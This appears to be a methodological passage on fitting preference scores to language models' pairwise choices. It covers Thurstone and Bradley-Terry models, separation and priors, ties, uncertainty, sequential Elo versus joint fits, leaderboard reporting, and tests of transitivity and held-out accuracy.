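### A mean and a variance for each item

Mazeika and colleagues used a more flexible version of Thurstone's model for their 500 outcomes. Each outcome has its own variance as well as its own mean, and

p(i beats j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ²(i) + σ²(j)))

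A high variance brings an item's choice probabilities closer to 50%. This could suit an outcome with a vague description, whose appeal depends on how the language model fills in the details. Suppose that A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −1, and variances of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. B beats C 84% of the time, while A beats B only 69% of the time, although the means differ by 1 in both cases. A beats C 84% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores that match the first two percentages would predict 92% for the third, so the Thurstone model's item variances let it fit patterns that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce.

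The extra flexibility requires more data. With n items, the model has n means and n variances. Two of these 2n numbers are a matter of convention, because Ameli and colleagues point out that two changes leave every probability the same. One is adding a constant to all the means. The other is multiplying all the means by some number t and all the variances by t². That leaves 2n − 2 numbers to estimate from n(n−1)/2 pairs. Three items have four unknowns and only three choice probabilities, so many different solutions fit the example exactly:

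| Variances of A, B and C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1.47 | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| 1.84, 1 and 1 | 1.42 | 0.74 |

Both rows predict exactly 80%, 70% and 90%. The gap between A and B is 1.4 times the gap between B and C in the first row and 1.9 times in the second. Further comparisons between these three items, however many, could not show which row is right.

With four items there are as many pairs as unknowns, and with more items the pairs outnumber the unknowns. But in a sparse design, an item may still have too few opponents. An item's variance affects how quickly its chance of winning changes with its opponent's strength, so estimating the variance requires both close and distant opponents. Two items with equal means split 50–50 whatever their variances. An adaptive design that favours close pairs, like the one Mazeika and colleagues used, therefore gives good information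 about the means and much less about the variances. Anyone interpreting a fitted variance, for instance as a sign of ambiguity, should first check whether it stays similar when they refit the model to different halves of the data.

Thurstone's most general formula also allows the impressions of two items to be correlated. Ameli and colleagues prove that these correlations can't be uniquely determined from choices, because they affect the choice probabilities only through the variance of the difference between the two impressions. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the impressions are independent.

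The means from this model are not log-odds. Mazeika and colleagues describe their scores as falling roughly between −3 and 3, but when two items' means differ by 1, the probability of choosing one over the other depends on both items' variances. A reader who has only the means can rank the outcomes but can't calculate how often one would be chosen over another.

### Items that never lose

Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons. The probability of this result is 62% if the gap between their scores is 3 log-odds, 94% if it is 5 and 99.95% if it is 10. Every increase in the gap makes the result more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and A has no finite best-fitting score, a condition called separation.

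Separation can affect groups of items as well as single ones. If a language model always picks harmless tasks over harmful ones, the fitted gap between the two groups is infinite, even if every task has both wins and losses within its own group. Hunter restates the exact condition for finite scores, which Lester Ford published in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must beat some item in the other at least once. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. A connected comparison graph is a weaker condition, which only guarantees that there is at most one best solution.

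Adding a term for position bias may require a stronger condition for finite scores. Hunter shows that scores in the home-advantage model are finite if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in the first group beats an item in the second when shown first, and some item in the first group does so when shown second. This condition requires every item to win and lose at least once in each position.

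A language model that chooses almost deterministically will often violate Ford's condition. If an item meets each of five opponents once and has a 99% chance of winning each time, it has a 95% chance of winning all five comparisons. Running each pair ten times lowers the chance that it wins every comparison only to 61%. The problem may get worse as language models improve, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more decisive choices.

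If the researcher records one hard outcome per pair and the language model never contradicts itself, the choices form a perfect ranking. The top item never loses, so no finite scores exist for the set as a whole. With one outcome per pair, finite scores require cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the researcher instead shows each pair in both orders, and the model's answer for a pair changes, each item in that pair gets one win. Position bias may then be all that keeps the scores finite, and the fitted distances would reflect how strong the bias is.

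The problem is often not obvious from a program's output. Newman's update gives an undefeated item an infinite strength in the first round, which is hard to miss. Zermelo's method would take infinitely many rounds to reach infinity, so a program that stops when the changes become small will report a large but ordinary-looking number that depends on the stopping rule. A simple check is to run the fit for ten times as many rounds and see whether the highest and lowest scores keep moving apart.

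In the Thurstone model with item variances, separation can take a different form. If the researcher has fixed the scale of the means, the model can fit a perfect ranking by shrinking all the variances towards zero. Any set of means in the right order then fits equally well, so the distances between the scores contain no information, even though the scores look reasonable.

Some researchers remove the items that cause separation. Hunter dropped four of the 87 drivers in a season of American car races because they finished last in every race they entered, and Newman dropped three of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance. Removing items is a poor solution for preference scores, because the most extreme items, such as tasks the model always avoids, may be the ones the researcher cares about most. Using token logits is better where they are available, because a 99.9% preference recorded as a probability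 has finite log-odds.

### Finite scores from a prior

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which scores are plausible. A penalty on large scores has the same effect. Both balance the data against the assumption that scores are not extreme, which keeps the scores finite.

Newman recommends a prior under which an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This has exactly the same effect as giving every item one win and one loss against an imaginary item whose score is fixed at zero. Chains of wins through the imaginary item then connect all the others, so Ford's condition always holds. When the real data are informative, the prior has a modest effect on the scores. In the three-item example, it shrinks the gap between A and C from 2.22 to 1.98.

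When the data show separation, the prior has a much larger effect. The table shows the fitted gap when A beats B ten times out of ten, under Newman's prior and under normal priors of different widths:

| Prior on each score | Gap in log-odds | Gap in Elo points | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.13 | 370 | 89% |
| One imaginary win and one loss | 2.76 | 479 | 94% |
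| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 3.83 | 665 | 98% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 5.83 | 1,013 | 99.7% |
| None | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The same ten results can give a gap of 370 or 1,013 Elo points, depending on the prior. If many items win or lose nearly all their comparisons, the choice of prior therefore partly determines the spread of the scores.

The gap between scores also depends on the number of comparisons. Under Newman's prior, ten wins out of ten give a gap of 2.76, and 100 out of 100 give 4.78. A study that runs more comparisons will find a wider spread than a smaller study, even if the language model is equally decisive in both, so it is risky to compare the spread of two models' scores unless the studies used the same prior and a similar number of comparisons per item.

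Using a very weak prior to avoid the choice creates a computing problem. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that fitting can become arbitrarily slow as the prior becomes flatter. A program may then stop long before it reaches the finite answer, so its stopping rule again affects the scores.

Researchers can choose the width of the prior by checking which value best predicts the probabilities of choices left out of the fit. They should report that width and refit the scores with priors half as wide and twice as wide. The order of the items usually changes little, but any conclusion that depends on the distances between scores should hold in all three fits.

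### Ties

Counting each tie as half a win for both items needs no new formula, but it treats a tie as evidence that weaker items sometimes beat stronger ones. Two models instead treat ties as a third outcome.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge calls a tie when the difference it perceives is smaller than some threshold η. With ν = e^η,

p(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + ν π(j))

The chance that j beats i has the same form with the items swapped, and the remaining probability goes to ties. The Davidson model (1970) makes the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie proportional to π(i), π(j) and ν√(π(i)π(j)), respectively. In both models, ties are most likely between items with equal scores.

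The choice can matter a lot when ties are common. Suppose that item i beats item j 6 times, loses twice and ties 12 times. Fitting this one pair gives:

| Treatment of ties | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 0.41 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.67 |
| Davidson | 1.10 |

The Davidson gap is the log-odds among the decisive answers only, which split 6 to 2. In a larger data set, the ties also affect the scores, because all the pairs share the same ν. A single ν may not fit every pair well. Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to about 1.37 million human comparisons of 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties, and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. They got a much better fit by letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs. Few studies of a language model's own choices have enough ties to justify this, and a forced choice avoids the problem by not allowing ties.

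### How uncertain the scores are

At a choice probability of p, one comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information, so the standard error of a gap estimated from n comparisons of the same pair is about

1 / √(n p(1 − p))

in log-odds. For 100 comparisons of one pair, this gives:

| True chance of winning | Standard error in log-odds | Standard error in Elo points | Chance of winning all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
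| 50% | 0.20 | 35 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 58 | almost 0 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 175 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3.16 | 550 | 90% |

When two items are each about 50% likely to win, 100 comparisons estimate the gap between their scores to within about 70 Elo points either way. When one item is 99% likely to win, the standard error is five times as large, and even that understates the uncertainty. More than a third of the time, the stronger item would win all 100 comparisons, and the estimated gap would be infinite. For this reason, Hunter warns against reading the usual standard errors as the true standard deviation of the estimates.

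Comparisons with other items make the estimated gap between two items more precise. In the three-item example, the ten comparisons between A and C alone would give a standard error of 1.06 for the gap between them. Adding the comparisons of each with B reduces it to 0.75. The fitted gap is 2.22, with a 95% interval from about 0.76 to 3.68, so A's chance of beating C could be anywhere from 68% to 98%. Ten comparisons per pair can establish the order of three well-separated items, but they give only a rough estimate of the distances between them.

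Fitting software calculates standard errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum, where sharper curvature means smaller errors. Ameli and colleagues show that this can't work for a single score, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the likelihood. Only differences between scores have a well-defined standard error, so an error bar on a single score depends on the chosen zero point.

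Hunter's racing example shows that such error bars can mislead. He fixed the score of one driver, who had entered only one race, at zero. Drivers who had entered all 36 races then had standard errors of about 1.05, most of which must have come from uncertainty about the reference driver. Setting the average score to zero avoids most of this problem. To decide whether one item ranks above another, a researcher should still calculate the standard error of the difference between their scores, because the errors in the separate scores are correlated.

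The bootstrap is an alternative that doesn't rely on the curvature formula. It works as follows:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original comparisons, with replacement, so that some comparisons appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the scores to the new data set with the same model, zero point and prior.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. For each gap of interest, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

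In a parametric bootstrap, the researcher instead simulates new choices from the fitted probabilities. Both versions can produce data with separation. Hunter points out that a simulated data set may violate Ford's condition even when the original data satisfied it. If the researcher resamples each pair's ten results in the three-item example, about 5% of the new data sets have no finite scores, usually because A wins every comparison. Excluding these data sets removes the largest gaps and makes the interval too narrow. The researcher can instead treat the gap as infinite when computing the interval, or use a prior in every fit, which makes the interval depend on the prior.

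The researcher also has to decide what to resample. If the language model answered the same prompt ten times, treating the answers as independent can make the intervals too narrow, because the answers all depend on the same wording. Resampling whole pairs, with all their answers kept together, partly accounts for this. Measuring how much the scores depend on the wording requires a separate run with different wording.

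## Computing Elo ratings and choosing their settings

Elo ratings use the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model but are updated one comparison at a time. All items start with the same rating, and after each comparison points move from the loser to the winner, with more points moving after a surprising result than an expected one. This lets a chess federation keep its ratings current without going back to old games. The advantage matters much less to a researcher studying a language model's choices, who usually has all the results before computing any scores. Elo also has several settings that change the scores.

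### The update rule

Before a comparison between items A and B, their current ratings R(A) and R(B) give the expected result for A, which is the predicted chance that it wins:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

After the comparison, the ratings change to

new R(A) = R(A) + K(S − E)

new R(B) = R(B) − K(S − E)

S is the actual result for A, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. K is the step size, the most points by which one comparison can change a rating.

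Suppose A, B and C all start at 1,000 points, K is 32, and the language model picks A over B, then A over C, then B over A:

| Result | Winner's expected result | Points moved | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| A beats B | 0.500 | 16.0 | 1,016.0 | 984.0 | 1,000.0 |
| A beats C | 0.523 | 15.3 | 1,031.3 | 984.0 | 984.7 |
| B beats A | 0.432 | 18.2 | 1,013.1 | 1,002.2 | 984.7 |

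In the first comparison the ratings are equal, so the winner gains half of K. A then has a slightly higher rating than C and gains a little less for beating it. B's win over A moves the most points because B had a somewhat lower rating.

The three ratings add up to 3,000 after every row, because one item gains exactly what the other loses. The average therefore stays at the starting value. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues started three simulated chatbots at 1,400, and the final ratings add up to 4,200 in every setting they tried. The total changes if the two sides use different values of K. In chess, K is usually 32 for novices and 16 for masters, so a novice who beats an equally rated master gains 16 points while the master loses 8.

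The fixed total also means that adding items later changes the ratings of existing ones. If a researcher adds ten unattractive tasks at 1,000 points each, the new tasks will lose points to the existing ones, whose ratings will rise even though the model's judgements of them haven't changed.

### Elo as a running approximation to a joint fit

For a single comparison, the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is S − E, the quantity that Elo multiplies by K. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the two formulas and conclude that each Elo update is one step up the Bradley-Terry likelihood, using one comparison. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) likewise describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size.

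A joint fit uses all the results at every step and repeats the steps until the scores stop changing. Elo instead takes a single step after each result, using only that result, as *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) explains. Because the step size never shrinks, Elo ratings computed from hard outcomes keep moving around the joint fit's scores, by an amount that depends on K.

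For small K, the standard deviation of the gap between two ratings is about √(173.7 × K) points in the long run, however many comparisons the researcher collects. The table also shows how many comparisons of a single pair it takes to halve an error in the gap:

| K | Long-run standard deviation of a gap | Comparisons to halve an error, even pair | Comparisons to halve an error, 90% favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
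| 32 | 75 points | 7 | 21 |
| 16 | 53 points | 15 | 41 |
| 4 | 26 points | 60 | 170 |
| 1 | 13 points | 240 | 670 |

With a large K, the ratings approach the right values quickly but then fluctuate a lot around them. The ratings are steadier if K is small, but they may still be far from the right values when the data run out.

### What the settings do

The starting value does not affect the gaps between final ratings if it is the same for all items. Starting at 1,500 instead of 1,000 adds 500 to every final rating.

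K affects the spread of the ratings as well as their noise. For the 30 results in the previous section's example, the Bradley-Terry fit put A 386 Elo points above C. One pass through the same results in random order gives an average gap of roughly 240 points with K = 32 and about 50 with K = 4. Both gaps are smaller than the fitted one because the ratings haven't had enough updates to move that far apart.

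The order of the comparisons matters because each update depends on the current ratings. If B's win over A comes first in the three updates above, instead of last, the final ratings are 1,017.4 for A, 998.5 for B and 984.1 for C. The gap between A and B grows from 10.9 to 18.9 points, although each has still beaten the other once. Order affects the ratings most when the data file is structured, for instance when it lists all of one item's comparisons together. Researchers should at least shuffle the results. They can also compute the ratings for many orders and average them, which removes most of the effect of order but not the effect of stopping too early.

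Going through the data several times keeps the ratings from stopping too early. With K = 32, ten passes through the 30 results bring the average gap between A and C close to 386 points. The extra passes add no evidence, so the researcher shouldn't count them as more comparisons when calculating uncertainty. The final ratings still depend on which comparisons came last.

A program that runs until the ratings stop changing may therefore run forever. Many programs stop after a fixed number of passes, and that number should also be reported. Researchers can also reduce K from pass to pass, so that the ratings settle on the joint fit, or average the ratings over the later passes. If some items never lose (separation), no finite joint fit exists and the ratings keep moving apart with more passes.

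### Hard and soft outcomes for one pair

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, define Elo for any outcome S between 0 and 1, not just 0, 0.5 or 1, so a researcher with token logits can use the choice probability as S. If the probability of picking A over B is 0.9, the updates raise A's rating until its expected result E is also 0.9. S − E is then zero and the ratings stop changing. The gap between the two ratings at that point is 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of picking A.

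The table shows the gap when a researcher updates a single pair again and again with K = 32, starting from equal ratings:

| Outcome recorded for A each time | After 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 43 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 175 | 375 | 382 | 382 |
| 0.99 | 216 | 585 | 794 | 798 |
| 1 (hard win) | 221 | 617 | 1,025 | none |

With a hard win, the gap keeps growing, because A's expected result approaches 1 without reaching it and each further win adds a few more points. Once the gap is large, each tenfold increase in the number of updates adds about 400 points. After 10,000 updates, the gap would be about 1,426 points.

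If a language model answers consistently and the researcher records only which token has the larger logit, a steady preference of 0.6 counts as a hard win every time. The Elo gap then depends on the number of updates instead of settling at 70 points. Soft outcomes also need enough updates to show how strong a preference is, because after ten updates, outcomes of 0.99 and 1 give almost the same gap.

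### Why chess players and language models need different methods

Elo gives recent results more weight than old ones. With K = 32 and two evenly matched players, a result loses half its influence after about seven more games between them. This is useful for rating a chess player who has improved since last year. Tang and colleagues found that players' skills did change over time in real game data, and showed that Elo's predictions have guarantees that hold despite such changes.

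A fixed language model choosing between fixed items doesn't change over time, so its first answer is as informative as its thousandth. Elo wastes data by giving earlier answers less weight. After 1,000 comparisons of an evenly matched pair, a Bradley-Terry fit has a standard error of about 11 points, while a single Elo run with K = 32 has a standard deviation of about 75 points. A Bradley-Terry fit would reach that precision with only 22 comparisons. It also gives the same scores regardless of the order of the results, and it can estimate position bias along with the scores.

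Elo can still be useful while the data are coming in, because it takes little computation to get rough ratings for choosing the next pairs. The researcher can then fit all the results jointly at the end.

If a company updates a hosted model during data collection, the assumption of a fixed model can fail, and a joint fit would average the old and new versions without any warning. Recording the exact model version and fitting the early and late comparisons separately guard against this better than Elo does, because they show whether the scores changed.

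### Evidence from language-model rankings

Most tests of Elo's stability come from rankings of chatbots, where people or judge models vote between two answers. The arithmetic is the same when the items being ranked are tasks or outcomes.

Boubdir and colleagues simulated matches, shuffled them into different orders and varied K. In one simulation, chatbot A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time, which implies a gap of 382 points between A and C. The gaps they obtained were:

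| | One order | Average over 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 269 | 267 |
| K = 16 | 483 | 376 |

With K = 16, processing the comparisons in a single order overstated the gap by about 100 points, and averaging over orders corrected it. With K = 1, order hardly mattered, but the gap was more than 100 points too small and averaging couldn't correct it. A small K can even reverse a ranking. When A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, the average over 100 orders with K = 1 put C 19 points above B. Both had started at 1,400, but B had lost many points to A, and C had not yet lost enough to B to fall below it. With K = 16, B finished 8 points ahead of C, close to the 7 points that a 51% win rate implies.

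Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging ratings over at least 100 orders of the comparisons and using a smaller K when items are close. Their results show that the smaller K is safe only with many comparisons.

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, doubt that averaging over shuffles is enough. They ran Elo twice on 2,858 comparisons of 11 chatbots, each time with 10,000 shuffles and K = 25. The two runs ranked one pair of chatbots in opposite orders, with a gap of more than ten points each time. Averaging 10,000 independent shuffles should reduce the random error from ordering to about half a point, so the ratings may not have been plain averages. The result is therefore weak evidence against averaging, but it shows that "10,000 permutations" does not fully describe a method.

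Liu and colleagues compared Elo with a joint fit on 4,321 human votes between 20 chatbots. After they averaged the Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles, the two methods predicted votes almost equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.1238 for Elo and 0.1234 for the joint fit. The rankings differed for a few chatbots of similar strength. Elo placed koala-13b above vicuna-7b, and the joint fit ranked them the other way round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Elo giving too much weight to koala-13b's many wins over weak opponents.

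Daynauth and colleagues held back a quarter of the votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and predicted them from the rest. Elo did better than Bradley-Terry, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.90 compared with 0.82. On the smaller data set, where every chatbot had a similar number of comparisons, both scored 0.87. The researchers suggest that Bradley-Terry overestimates chatbots with lopsided records, such as GPT-4-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo won about 76% of its matches, which is not very lopsided, so the reason for the difference remains unclear. Bradley-Terry did better on another test, which looked at cases where one chatbot usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third. Bradley-Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Elo. Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo for ranking language models because its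 results changed so much with K.

### Why the leaderboards changed method

Chatbot Arena originally ranked chatbots with sequential Elo. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a two-part tutorial, reproduces code from the leaderboard's notebook with K = 4. According to the tutorial's second part, ratings in a notebook demonstration shifted substantially when the same matches were run in reverse order.

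LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), published when the operators had over 130,000 votes, explains why they moved to Bradley-Terry. They had first tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable but still let new chatbots rise quickly. They then averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the match order, which made them stable. They also used these shuffles to estimate confidence intervals, which were too wide because they included the noise from match order.

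LMSYS says chess methods were a poor fit because it had the complete history of every match, so it didn't need a method that works one game at a time, and because most of the chatbots didn't change. The average ratings from the old and new methods were very similar, and the rankings were almost the same. The main gain was in the confidence intervals, which became wider for new chatbots with few votes, as they should be.

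The change also forced LMSYS to separate versions of the same commercial model, which it had previously combined. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 were rated 1201 and 1152. LMSYS could not tell whether people really preferred the older version or whether the users and the opponents had changed between the two periods.

LMArena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, still uses this approach. The software behind all its current rankings, which it has published, fits a Bradley-Terry model and calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of by bootstrapping.

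### Papers that report "Elo"

Papers often use the name Elo for scores that they don't compute with sequential Elo updates. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, fits a Bradley-Terry model in a section called "Elo Rating". *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports "Bradley-Terry Elo ratings", and *The Token Games* (2026) calls its jointly fitted scores Elo ratings. Ameli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Chatbot Arena relies on the Elo system, but cited the papers behind the Bradley-Terry model. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does run sequential Elo, then adds a Bradley-Terry fit because sequential ratings depend on the order of the comparisons.

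In most of these papers "Elo" refers only to the unit, and even that can be ambiguous. *GeoArena* (2025) multiplies its fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000. This gives standard Elo points if the scores are base-10 logarithms of odds. If they are natural log-odds, the correct factor is 173.7, and multiplying by 400 would make every gap between scores 2.3 times too wide.

The reference point varies too. *The Token Games* fixes the model whose name comes first in the alphabet at 1,000, while *DiagnosticIQ* sets the average to 1,500. A rating of 1,200 is therefore below average in *DiagnosticIQ* but could be above average in *The Token Games*.

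*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) is a good example of full reporting. It gives the number of matches (87,958 among 167 players), the method for choosing opponents, the size of the penalty on large scores and the conversion formula, and it states that ties count as half-wins. It sets one model's score at 1,000, using a model of middling strength to keep the confidence intervals narrow. The intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the prompts, and rankings from two separate halves of the prompts had a correlation of 0.989.

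To reproduce a set of Elo numbers, a reader needs to know:

- whether the researchers updated the ratings one comparison at a time or fitted them jointly
- how many points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, and which item or average sits at the round number
- whether the outcomes were hard or soft, and what happened to ties, refusals and the two presentation orders
- which pairs the model compared, and how often
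- for sequential ratings, the starting value, K and any changes to it, the order or random seed, the number of passes, the stopping rule, and whether the published rating is the last value or an average
- for joint fits, the exact formula for any prior or penalty (a penalty of 0.01 has a very different effect on a sum over all comparisons than on an average)
- how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, including whether they resampled single answers, pairs or prompts

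The raw comparisons are more useful than any of these details, because with them a reader can fit the scores again with different settings.

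## Checking that one scale fits the choices

A reader who has the raw comparisons can also check whether a single scale describes the language model's choices. Fitting software returns a score for every item even if no such scale exists.

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 70% of the time. Each item beats one opponent 70% of the time and the other 30%, so all three win half of their comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit matches each item's total wins, so it gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and collecting more data would not reduce the error. A reader who saw only the scores would think the model was indifferent among the three items.

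### What a single scale requires

A model's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Because a language model's choices can vary from one call to the next, researchers use probabilistic versions of this rule. In one version, if the model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must also pick A over C at least half the time.

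- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that it also picks A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that it picks A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C.

The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than both, because the log-odds for the first two pairs must add up to the log-odds for the third. If the model picks A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, the possibilities for A against C are:

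| Chance of picking A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | fails | fails | fails |
| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 75% | holds | holds | fails |
| 84% | holds | holds | holds |

A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each item always satisfies weak transitivity but can break strong transitivity. If A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −1 and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5, then B beats C 84% of the time but A beats C only 75% of the time. A failure of strong transitivity therefore doesn't prove that the items have no single order.

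### Counting cycles

A simple check is to draw many groups of three items and count how many form a cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of groups, because two of the eight possible sets of three answers form a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues did this for their 500 outcomes with 18 open-source and five proprietary models. The chance of a cycle fell sharply as results improved on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and was below 1% for the largest models. More capable models also had stronger preferences on average, and the fitted scores predicted their held-out choices more accurately. The researchers concluded that large models have coherent preferences. Autenrieth found a similarly low rate in GPT-5.1's choices between teaching scenarios, with 22 cycles in 10,000 groups.

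However, a low cycle rate can simply mean that the choices were decisive. If a researcher draws one answer for each pair, some cycles appear by chance even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. For three equally spaced items, the expected rates are:

| Chance of picking each item over the next one down | Expected share of cycles |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 2% |
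| 99% | 0.02% |

The cycle rate therefore falls when the items are further apart, as many of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are. Many of Autenrieth's comparisons were also easy. He wrote supportive, neutral and contradictory versions of each teaching principle, and GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of the pairs.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between Quora questions. More capable models formed fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences (0.51). Stronger preferences automatically reduce cycles, so these results are not independent evidence of coherence. Position bias also contributes to the correlation between capability and cycles. Without the six most position-biased models, that correlation weakened from −0.67 to −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which is not statistically significant for 14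 models.

A researcher can separate coherence from decisiveness by simulating answers from the fitted scores and counting the cycles in them. If the real answers contain many more cycles than the simulated ones, a single scale doesn't fit.

### Where researchers have found inconsistency

Language model judges produce cycles at very different rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

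*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied two older judges in more detail. Each judge compared chatbots' answers to the same instruction in both orders, and the researchers averaged its token probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo formed cycles on 4% to 6% of instructions when the best and worst of the three chatbots were far apart in quality, and on 8% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo formed cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions in every case, close to the rate for random answers, and position bias affected more than 96% of its instructions. Position bias can't be the only cause of cycles, though, because GPT-4-Turbo formed some even on instructions where the order never changed its preference.

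When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots, but smaller mismatches remained. The judge rated GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o as equal and preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If one scale fit these choices exactly, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Researchers who score individual tasks or outcomes can't average over instructions this way, so a low cycle rate among chatbots is weak evidence that single items will have few cycles.

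*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* presents the most direct challenge to a single scale. The researchers asked seven open-weight models about every pair in sets of 50 items, using four wordings, both orders of presentation and random labels for the options. They compared how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity with the shortfall expected from a single preference ordering plus random noise, and rejected the single ordering in nearly all cases. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

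The test assumes equal noise for every item, so failing it doesn't rule out the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used. But that model could not explain the athlete example, because it never produces true cycles. A statistically significant result also doesn't show that the misfit is large. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 5.7% of groups of three broke strong transitivity. The rate was 13.8% for groups that included Denver, so part of the problem came from one city.

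These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues in *Utility Engineering*. Its largest models were much bigger than the open-weight models in the later paper, and its outcomes were more varied than a list of jokes or cities. The later paper also uses a stricter standard, because a model whose preferences almost never form a cycle can still make choices whose probabilities don't fit one scale.

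### Held-out accuracy

Another check is to leave some pairs out of the fit, predict that the model will pick the item with the higher score, and count how often this is right. The researcher should leave out all the answers to a pair together, because otherwise the fit will have used answers to the same question. In the 70% cycle, fitting only A against B and B against C would predict that A beats C 84% of the time, when it actually wins 30%. Autenrieth measured his accuracy of 92.79% on the same pairs he used for the fit, although with 10,296 pairs and only 144 scenarios, the fit can't overfit much.

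Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured held-out accuracy for seven recent models before testing whether the scores predicted other behaviour. They fitted each model's choices separately in four sets of outcomes, which gave 28 fits. In three of the sets, each outcome combined a group with a number saved, such as 1,000 people of one religion, and the fourth set contained political policies. They asked about each selected pair in both orders at temperature 0 and held out 5% of all pairs.

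| Outcomes | Number of outcomes | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 168 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Animals | 156 | 0.937 | 0.916 | 0.959 |
| Countries | 150 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.952 |
| Policies | 136 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.958 |
| All 28 fits | | 0.944 | 0.889 | 1.000 |

The differences between models are small, with averages from 0.934 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.956 for Qwen3.6 Plus. Each policy fit had 459 held-out pairs, so an accuracy of 0.889 has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

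Someone who knew only that the models prefer to save more lives could predict many of the choices. In the religion set, the top three outcomes for every model saved 1,000 people and the bottom three saved one. Within a single religion, species or country, the average rank correlation between the scores and the number saved was 0.9998. The policies don't specify a number of people saved, so their average of 0.921 is the more informative result.

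### Why accuracy doesn't test the distances

High held-out accuracy shows that the items have a stable order, but not that the distances between their scores mean anything, because accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. If a model always chooses according to a fixed ranking of five items, the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 predict every choice, and so do the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500.

Zhou and Ackerman's design provides little information about how far apart options are on the scale, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one can look the same at temperature 0.

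A calibration check tests the distances between scores more directly. The researcher groups held-out pairs by the favourite's predicted chance of winning and checks how often the language model picked the favourite. When that chance is about 75%, the favourite should win about 75% of the time. If it wins 95% of the time, the fitted gaps are too small, and if it wins 60% of the time, they are too large.

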